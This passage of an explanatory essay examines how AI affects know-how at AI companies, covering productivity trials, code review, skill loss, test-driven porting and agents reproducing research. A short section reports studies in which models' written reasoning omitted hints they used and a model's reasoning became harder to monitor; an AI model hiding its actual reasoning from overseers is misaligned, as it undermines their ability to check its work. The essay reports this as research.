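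The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still thought AI had cut it by 20%, which is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's staff survey.

METR considered many explanations for the slowdown and listed unwritten knowledge of the repository among the likely contributors. The developers knew which odd-looking code was there for a reason and where a change belonged, but the AI lacked that information. The slowdown also tended to be larger on tasks that a developer knew well. Other causes probably contributed too, including the size of the projects and the models' unreliability, and the trial wasn't designed to measure each one separately.

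METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), found instead that developers returning from the first study were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. The comparison had also become less reliable, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than METR measured.

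The change is consistent with agents getting better at finding context in the code, or with developers starting to write it down for them. The models had also improved overall, and METR's data can't separate these explanations. The 2025 result is now mainly useful as a historical record of how much experienced developers knew about their projects that a capable program couldn't get from the files.

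### What a model learned from the best support staff

Lopopolo's engineers had to notice what they knew before they could have it written down. But a model can sometimes pick up a practice from records made for other purposes. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), studies such a case.

The economists studied 5,172 workers who answered customer-support questions by text chat at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developers had trained it on earlier conversations and information about which ones had gone well. Workers got access at different times, so the economists could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting.

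The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained roughly twice that, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Two further findings suggest that the model was spreading the best workers' practices. Weaker workers' wording moved closer to that of stronger workers. And during outages, people who had used the assistant for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

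None of the best workers had to write a guide, or even know what made them good. In Cowan, David and Foray's terms, the experts' cost of writing down what they knew had fallen almost to nothing, although they also received nothing extra for what the model learned from their conversations. Managers could read each suggestion, but the general pattern behind the suggestions was in the model's weights, so the company had codified the practice without necessarily being able to state it.

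Support work is an easy case because customers have the same problems again and again, a conversation records nearly everything the worker did, and the company soon knows whether the customer was satisfied. A model can learn from thousands of examples of each kind of problem. Troubleshooting a training cluster is similar in some of these ways, which may be why OpenAI's office hours emptied. Choosing the design of the next frontier model is very different, because a company makes that choice a few times a year at most, waits months for the outcome, and may never learn which part of the decision caused it. The study is therefore good evidence about routine technical help inside an AI company, but little evidence about research judgement.

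### Porting Bun

Tests are another way to keep knowledge after the people who had it have forgotten or left. One example is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun in July 2026. A port here means rewriting a program in another programming language without changing its behaviour. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Anthropic bought his company in December 2025.

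A mature program contains thousands of small decisions. Suppose a user reported that the program crashed when a file disappeared while being read. A developer added three lines to handle this and forgot about them. Years later, those lines look pointless, and someone rewriting the program might well leave them out. In the past, only a colleague who remembered the crash could have prevented that.

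A careful developer also adds a test, a short program that makes a file disappear at the wrong moment and checks that nothing crashes. The test records what the software must do, which is enough for a port, even though it doesn't record who reported the problem or what the developer was thinking. Bun's tests are particularly suitable because most of them are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that use Bun from the outside, so they still work when Bun is rewritten in another language.

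An agent doing this kind of port can translate one part of the program, run the tests, read the failures and correct the code, repeating this until the tests pass. It doesn't need anyone to explain the three odd lines, because if it leaves them out, a test fails and the agent can see what went wrong. A thousand such tests can replace many conversations with the original authors. The old program also still runs, so the agent can compare the two versions wherever the tests are unclear.

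Tests can't replace all of the engineers' know-how, because a program can pass every test and still be slower, use more memory, or fail in a situation nobody thought to test. Sumner was also the program's main author and could draw on his memory of it, so his port can't show how a team of strangers would have managed. But it does show that tests are a place to look for a company's know-how when its staff can't explain their code. A rival with the tests would have a precise description of what the code has to do, which is much more than Collins's laser builders got from a circuit diagram.

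### Research without a test suite

Agents do best in AI research where something like Bun's tests exists. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. The goal is clear, and a wrong answer shows up at once. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how slow the starting code is.

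The safety research project that Anthropic's agents carried out in parallel was more open-ended: finding a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The score captured most of what the researchers wanted but not the part that mattered for real use, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

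Research judgement is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the same copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The researchers' good decisions evidently rested on something the models couldn't get from the record of the session.

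A frontier training run is also a very slow test. An agent can run a ten-minute test suite 144 times in a day, while a company whose training runs take three months gets four results a year from a given set of chips. Small experiments are quicker but less reliable.

A test also checks only for problems that somebody has already thought to look for. Anyone could write a check for SmolLM3's random-seed fault once Hugging Face had found it, but nobody had a reason to before then. Nvidia's engineers couldn't explain the Nemotron failure, so there is still nothing definite to check for. Agents can make a company's past discoveries explicit very thoroughly without making the next unexpected problem any easier to deal with.

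NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on specific technical expertise. One would expect this if the company could increasingly get specific expertise from its files and agents but still had to get judgement from people.

### Who gets to read the files

All this writing happens inside the companies, and a rival can't read it unless it leaks or the company publishes it. METR saw much of Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful from the public report, saying it could help other developers. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a competitor would want. OpenAI gave some thought to publishing even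 one measure of how well its models predict text because, as its *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges, doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

Better records may make honest copying harder. If know-how is kept in a folder of skills and decision logs, a researcher who changes jobs may never have learned it, and taking the folder would be theft. A company that relies on written know-how could therefore lose less when people leave.

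A company that writes its know-how down for agents could lose far more in a single theft. A thief who copied a repository like Lopopolo's would get design documents like those Linwei Ding took, along with the code, the tests, the reasons for many of the decisions, and instructions that an agent could start following the same day. Some of the instructions wouldn't work elsewhere, because they would refer to internal tools and particular machines. But the more thoroughly the company had written down its know-how, the less the thief would have to learn from its staff.

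## The case that AI engineering makes know-how harder to understand

An agent can often work from a folder of instructions, tests and decision logs. A person who has to change the system also needs to know why it is built the way it is. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought no document could supply this. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

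### Naur's theory of programs

Naur gives the example of a group that had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The group agreed to help a second group build a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, full documentation and long written discussions of the design, and could ask for advice. It sent its plans to the first group for review. In several major cases, the plans ignored features that the documentation discussed at length and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

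Other programmers later took over the second compiler without help from the first group. About ten years on, someone from the first group learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that all the additions had made it useless.

Collins's laser builders lacked a detail that nobody had written down, whereas the second compiler group had the right pages but didn't see that they applied. In Naur's other example, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, the people who ran it also had full documentation, as well as guidance from the producer. Yet they regularly got into difficulties that the producer's own fault-finders cleared up easily. The fault-finders had worked on the system since its design, and couldn't think of any further document that would have helped them.

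Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why it is written that way, and how best to add something new. This last skill requires noticing that the new thing resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, and compared them to the resemblance between faces, much as Polanyi had done.

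Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it. The program dies when that team breaks up, although it may keep running and producing useful results. People notice only when they need a change and nobody can say sensibly how to make it. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to discard the old program and start again.

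Naur's two cases, drawn from his own or his acquaintances' experience, can't support a claim that strong. They show that competent people misread good documentation and that the authors could correct them quickly. Naur softened the claim by allowing that a new team might, with great effort, develop its own theory that didn't quite match the code.

### When nobody had the theory to begin with

Naur assumed that somebody had once understood the program. Even bomb designers with no test experience inherit simulation codes that earlier designers understood. If an agent writes most of a program and people only skim it, the program may start out in the condition Naur called death.

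In practice, the engineers would probably have part of the theory. They would know what the program is for and how its main pieces fit together, but not why a particular function is written the way it is. Managers have always been in this position with code their staff wrote, but they could ask the author. How much of the theory the engineers have depends on how closely they read the agent's code, and several studies have measured how much of it they review.

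### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company would measure output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

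| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI after allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

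The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If the percentages in the table cover about the same period, every 100 pull requests at the start became 310. The number with a written human comment went from 39 to

310 × 0.21 ≈ 65,

and the number that no human reviewed went from 11 to

310 × 0.32 ≈ 99.

People were therefore doing more careful reviewing in total than before, but about nine times as many changes were going in without any.

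The study did not test whether developers understood the code. A reviewer may read every line of a change and approve it without comment, or may comment after noticing only a spelling mistake. The comparison between individual pull requests is also more reassuring than the totals. For the same developer in the same month, an AI-written pull request was about as likely as any other to get a human review. After June 2025, it also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

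The steady revert rate shows that the extra code didn't fail in ways that people noticed and quickly undid, but it doesn't show much about how well they understood the code. Naur's compiler decayed over about ten years, and a count of reverts over the first ten months might well have looked fine. He et al. similarly warn that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and how hard the code will be to maintain. They also think the company was an unusually favourable place to use AI.

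Evidence from AI developers themselves is thinner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed over time. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished once the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Frontier developers' most important code is private, and companies may review it either more or less strictly than public code.

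Review is much rarer across GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests there received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI help also closed without an explicit review. But many GitHub projects are small or experimental and have nobody available to review code.

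### Asking Claude first

Besides reviewing, engineers come to understand a system by asking colleagues and by getting stuck. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they now asked Claude many questions they would once have asked a colleague. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but said the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

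Other employees said their skills were fading. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the fault, and "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer never builds that model, which sounds a lot like what Naur called a theory. Anthropic calls the resulting problem the "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to check Claude's work, but relying on Claude may erode those skills. Some engineers now solve an occasional problem without Claude to stay in practice.

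Others weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed, and about half said they worked with their teams as much as before. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still supervising closely. The survey wasn't anonymous, people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer, and Claude has taken on far more of the work since. The survey is a good record of what staff had noticed by 2025, but it can't show that anyone's skills had declined.

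### Learning a new library with AI

A randomised trial gives better evidence, though about a narrower question. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half were allowed to ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

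The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic's post about the trial gives average scores of 50% and 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The people without AI made more mistakes during the task and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

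Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
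| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups were very small, and participants chose how to work, so the curious ones may already have been better learners. Still, the difference between 39% and 86% is striking because both groups let the AI write the code. It suggests that engineers can understand generated code if they take a few minutes to question it.

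The engineer and blogger Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who hand over a task learn less from it. But he points out that about half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and that the rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. The assistant, GPT-4o, was also old by then. His main objection is that faster engineers complete more tasks. If they learned 75% as much from each task, they would break even at

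1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33

times as many tasks. He and colleagues' estimate of a 1.46-fold increase would put them slightly ahead. But that sum treats learning as something that simply adds up, and Goedecke himself expects the faster engineers to gain breadth at the expense of depth. Knowing a little about twenty parts of a training system may not help much when one of them fails in a way nobody has seen before.

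### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the Trio trial exactly, but two newer experiments tested something closer to Naur's concern, whether people understand programs they have just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the program themselves.

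The agent's users built better pages in less time, but their understanding of the pages was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. The agent had shown them each change and summarised what it did, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the gap. Students who accepted its edits automatically tended to do worst. Novices with an agent also produced pages as accurate as the experts' but understood them less, so it was no longer possible to tell from the finished work who understood it.

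The students then had to extend their own pages without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, because they started from more complete pages, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this head start. Someone who cares only about the next feature might still reasonably prefer the more complete page.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers each solved one small Java problem with AI and another without. The researchers then planted errors in the results and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants worked 20% faster in code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. The gap was much larger among students. Only 36% of participants said they understood their own code better. The paper also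 cites an experiment on 21 people that found no major difference.

Outside ordinary programming, the results depend on who does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Those with a basic AI tutor did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. In another trial, 968 people practised a conversation skill themselves while the AI only assessed and guided them, and improved by nearly one standard deviation.

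Two other studies suggest the same, though neither assigned AI use at random. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked for help solved 3.86. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of heavier AI use to slower improvement, except among those connected to elite teams.

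The programming experiments all used small programs and lasted a few hours at most. None followed an apprentice for the years it takes to become good at training frontier models. The experiments support the claim that people who hand over a task and don't ask questions learn little from it. Whether frontier developers are losing the ability to understand their own systems is a much larger question, and nobody has measured it well yet.

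### A readable discovery and an unreadable one

The difficulty so far has been that people don't read or question what an agent writes. But some methods found by machines would puzzle even an engineer who studied them carefully, and two systems from Google DeepMind show how this can happen.

AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it. The models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Its results are ordinary code. One of them helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a waiting job, and Google says it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule gives each machine the score

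−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, m is the share of its free memory, and the highest score wins.

An engineer can work out roughly why this makes sense. The sum c/m + m/c is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up processor and memory at the same rate. If a job would take 20% of each, the score is −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processor and 40% of the memory, the score is −4.75. Avoiding the second machine makes Google less likely to end up with processors that stand idle because their memory is full.

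But that reason came after the system had found the rule. The formula doesn't show why the four terms should count equally, or why this version works better than similar ones. The system kept it because it scored well on simulations of Google's workload. If the workload changed, an engineer might not know which term to adjust, and would probably run the search again. DeepMind's engineers preferred the formula to a neural network partly because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

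DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2025, searched for a new rule for adjusting an AI system during reinforcement learning. Researchers normally write such a rule as a formula, but in DiscoRL the rule is a neural network. It takes in a record of a learner's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the learner to move towards. Many learners played games using these targets, and the system adjusted the network's weights to increase the learners' rewards.

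The version of the rule that DeepMind developed on 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games, and also did well on games it hadn't encountered. The researchers could see that some of the learners' predictions changed shortly before large rewards, so they had some idea of what the network was tracking. But they could only write the rule down as a long list of weights, which an engineer couldn't follow.

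DiscoRL's rule is opaque, meaning nobody can tell what it does in a given case without running it. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is readable, but nobody fully knows the reasons for it. An engineer can still check a readable method by hand, copy it from a page and try small changes without knowing the reasons for it. The weights of an opaque method are just as easy to copy, but the engineer can't tell which of them to change. People also produce methods without known reasons, such as DeepSeek's two remedies for unstable training.

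A thief could easily copy either kind of method. But if the method stopped working on a new machine or a larger model, the original developer might have no better idea than the thief how to fix it.

### Is understanding necessary?

People wrote plenty of code that nobody understood long before agents existed. Naur described one example, a compiler, in 1985. Agent-written code should therefore be compared with the average old program, whose authors have left and whose documentation is out of date.

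Old code slowed developers down, though, and AI doesn't seem to have changed that. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. If lost understanding explains the rest, it slows people down even when they have agents to help, and it could do the same in today's fast-growing repositories in a few years.

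Testing can also make up for a lack of understanding. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. Anyone can prove it correct by working through the algebra, even without knowing why such a method exists. Most engineering results can't be proved this way. Tests of DiscoRL's rule on new games are good evidence about similar games, but without knowing why the rule works, it is hard to say how different a task could be before the rule fails. Frontier developers have the same problem when they extrapolate from small training runs.

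### Explanations on request

The best reply to Naur may be that a program can now come with something like its author. An engineer can ask an agent as often as necessary what a piece of code does, why it is there and what would break without it, though this helps only if the answers are true. In the Trio trial, the people who asked such questions did well on the quiz.

An explanation written afterwards may be plausible and still wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

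The reasoning that a model writes before it answers does not always show how it reached the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, slipped hints into test questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

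These results are about whether a model describes its own thinking accurately, which an engineer often doesn't need. If an agent explains that the three odd lines in the Bun example deal with a file that disappears, the engineer can delete them and see whether the program crashes. If it does, the explanation is good enough to work with, whatever went on inside the model when it wrote the code. Naur's warning about revived programs also applies here, since an agent that reads old code may form a sensible theory that differs from the one the code was built on. The engineer will find the difference only by testing a case where the two theories predict different results.

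An agent's account of why DeepSeek's remedies keep training stable would be much harder to check than an explanation of a file-handling bug, which takes a minute to check. Someone would have to remove a remedy and train again, perhaps for trillions of tokens, because a smaller run might never become unstable.

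## Whether AI systems can carry or rebuild know-how without people

Perhaps nobody at DeepSeek can say why its remedies for unstable training work, but any engineer can copy them into another program. Collins's laser builders couldn't send know-how they couldn't put into words, so someone had to visit. Studies of that period could therefore treat whether anyone can state a piece of know-how and whether anyone can copy it as the same question, but with AI systems the answers often differ.

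| | Cheap to copy | Costly to copy |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state it** | Published code | A fully documented data centre |
| **People can't state it, or haven't** | Model weights | A team's judgement |

If a company published every drawing and recovery procedure for its data centre, a rival would still have to buy the chips and find the electricity. A team's judgement about which odd-looking training runs are healthy usually takes years of shared work to pass on. An engineer can write down every number in a model's weights but can't learn the model's skill by reading them. Copying the weights, and the skill with them, takes only as long as moving a large file.

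The commercial TEA laser also packaged know-how in a product, but a factory had to build each one. Unlike the laser, which couldn't help its owner design a better one, a model that can do AI engineering might help its owner build the next model.

### Patel's argument about copied workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), applies this to whole companies. He imagines Google with a million AI software engineers copied from AI equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its best-known engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact".

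A human organisation has to train each recruit separately, so if training one person costs F, training N people costs N × F. A company with AI workers would pay F once, plus the cost of the computing power to run N copies. An American weapons designer took about five years to become useful, so fifty of them needed about 250 person-years of training, while fifty copies of one AI designer would need the training only once. Patel concludes that a company could afford to train its AI workers far more deeply than it trains people, and could give them detailed knowledge of every system it relies on.

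The company could also copy a team that works well together. This would remove one of the main drawbacks of hiring, which is that recruits leave their colleagues behind. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks excellent corporations don't clone themselves because they consist of people. Patel expects the copies to pass what they learn back to a central model, through written summaries or direct changes to its weights.

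He was describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and was only "25% sure" that companies of them would work roughly like this. His basic point also holds for weaker systems, since copying a model's weights copies whatever skill is in them, but it doesn't establish how much of a company's know-how the weights contain.

### What would have to be in the file

Training a model doesn't by itself teach the model how to train one. A frontier model learns about its developer's failed runs, abandoned designs and hardware problems only if the developer includes records of them in the training data or lets the model practise that work. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied learned from records of a company's support conversations, but such conversations capture nearly all of a support agent's job.

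People also keep learning after they start work, which current models mostly don't do. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* discusses a later essay in which Patel gives this as a reason to expect slower progress, though Zvi is less sceptical than Patel about several of the obstacles. A developer can partly get round the problem by training the model again on recent records or by giving it stored notes from earlier sessions. Anyone copying the system would then need those notes too.

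Much of the know-how may be in the tools around the model rather than in its weights. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI deliberately put its design decisions and rules into a repository that its agent reads. Someone who copied only the agent's weights would get a model that is good at general programming but lacks the repository's contents.

The copier also needs similar infrastructure. A model that has learned which alarms matter on one cluster may misjudge them on another, as an experienced human team might. And every copy needs chips to run on. Patel writes that the limiting factor becomes "just compute", but that is a significant limit for a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips, which could run about a tenth as many copies.

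The AI company Thinking Machines has made a broader objection, reported in the Wall Street Journal and quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026). The company cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and belongs to the people who gained it through their work. It thinks anyone who tries to gather such knowledge for one central AI system will have the same difficulty.

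This counts more against Patel's central model than against copying, because a company that duplicates one skilled worker doesn't have to gather everyone's knowledge first. Hayek was also writing about people, whose knowledge an employer can't inspect the way it can inspect an agent's transcripts. But it's hard to answer the objection that such knowledge is "fleeting", because a copy made on Monday doesn't know which machines failed on Tuesday.

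Copying an AI system also copies its blind spots. Weapons designers relied on colleagues with different experience to criticise their proposals, and fifty copies of one AI designer might all miss the same flaw.

### Leaks through files instead of staff

Patel points out that General Motors can hire as many Tesla engineers as it likes, but can't get Tesla's self-driving model, or the driving data behind it, without theft. He expects companies to depend more on such intellectual property if labour becomes easy to copy.

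Anyone who copied a frontier developer's model weights would then get all the know-how the model had learned, whereas an engineer who joins a rival takes only what she remembers. The developer would notice an engineer leaving but might not notice the copying, since it would still have the original. Non-competes and share schemes offer no protection against copying. But a company can guard one file much more closely than the memories of several thousand employees, and taking the file is plainly illegal, while hiring an engineer is legal.

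A stolen model, unlike Linwei Ding's PDFs, could also answer some questions about the work it had learned. The answers might be wrong, but a thief could test many of them by running code. The copy would lack anything the original developer learned after the theft, so the thief's advantage from it might last only months unless the thief could continue the research.

A developer can also reduce what imitators learn from a model's outputs by letting only its own staff use the model, which leaves outsiders very little to distil. The developer gives up the revenue from selling access, and some outputs still reach outsiders through published code, papers and products. Even so, a company has a reason to keep its best model internal if the model is more valuable for doing research than as a product.

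### Rebuilding known methods in the NanoGPT speedrun

A follower without access to the leader's model can still ask its own AI systems to rebuild the know-how from published text. Researchers have tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. In a note from April 2026, METR counted 77 records since May 2024 that cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code and a description, so a tester can withhold the new code and see whether an agent can reproduce the result from the description.

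*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks built this way. An agent received the previous record's program and, in some versions, a hint about the improvement. Hints ranged from pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to a description like one in a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the agents of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements, much as the laser builders struggled to get a laser working from a correct description.

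Newer agents do much better. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Entrants could change only how training adjusts the weights, along with a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs by the two agents combined, Claude Opus 4.7 had reduced the count to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

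A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, took away internet access. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than a week. Agents started with a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps and so closed

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

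of the gap. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ideas all resembled published ones, which the models may well have met in training.

Most models proposed similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, or treated a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against the idea. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed.

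The instructions also slightly overstated how much results vary by chance, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the variation themselves. In 42 of those runs, they discovered that the same program with the same random seed gives slightly different results each time because the chips don't behave identically, a fact Prime Intellect had deliberately left out. The Glasgow physicists learned such facts about their equipment by working beside Checkhov. The agents had no teacher, but they could repeat an experiment far more often than anyone could repeat one that involves hanging a crystal.

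The results also suggest that most of this skill was in the models' weights. After 24 hours with the same tools (Anthropic's Claude Code), DeepSeek V4 Pro's best run had closed 12% of the gap, Claude Sonnet 5's 25%, and Fable 5's 41%. Kimi K3 had closed 22% with one set of tools and 24% with another. Luck affected all these runs, and Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models best, but changing the model mattered far more than changing the tools.

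In METR's classification, ideas that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest a factor of 1.6. Public knowledge, applied well, therefore accounts for a factor of about 20 out of the total of 31. One AI system also found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a small fault that people had missed for months. A fault of much the same kind spoiled SmolLM3's first run.

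A frontier developer's program leaves far less room for improvement than the speedrun's first entry did. METR warns that what helps a model with 124 million weights may not help one a thousand times larger. In a note from July 2026, METR adds that agents might solve many "toy" problems without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. Rebuilding a published trick is also easier than rebuilding one that a company has never mentioned.

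### Reproducing whole papers

Replicating a research paper demands more of an agent than reproducing a speedrun record, because the agent has to write all the code and run all the experiments. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 20 machine-learning papers, whose authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

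The PaperBench team also recruited people with strong machine-learning backgrounds to try some of the papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that people scored 41% and an agent 27% on the papers both attempted. According to the same survey, tests this old are a poor basis for judging current systems. Agents' top score on a set of machine-learning competitions, for example, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% sixteen months later.

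Two newer tests cover other sciences. In *PRBench* (March 2026), the best agent scored 34% on 30 physics papers, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. The agents understood the methods better than they reproduced the numbers. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) has 93 tasks from several disciplines and gives these results for some of the strongest models.

| Model | Average partial score | Tasks fully reproduced |
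|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 8% |

A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent scores above 90%, which GPT-6 Astra managed on 13 of them. Some of the distance between the columns is what one would expect when a job has many parts. If a task had twenty essential steps and an agent got each one right 95% of the time, independently, it would complete the whole task only

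0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. The agents were also weakest at validation. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% on modelling, 69% on execution and 53% on validation, and the other models showed the same weakness.

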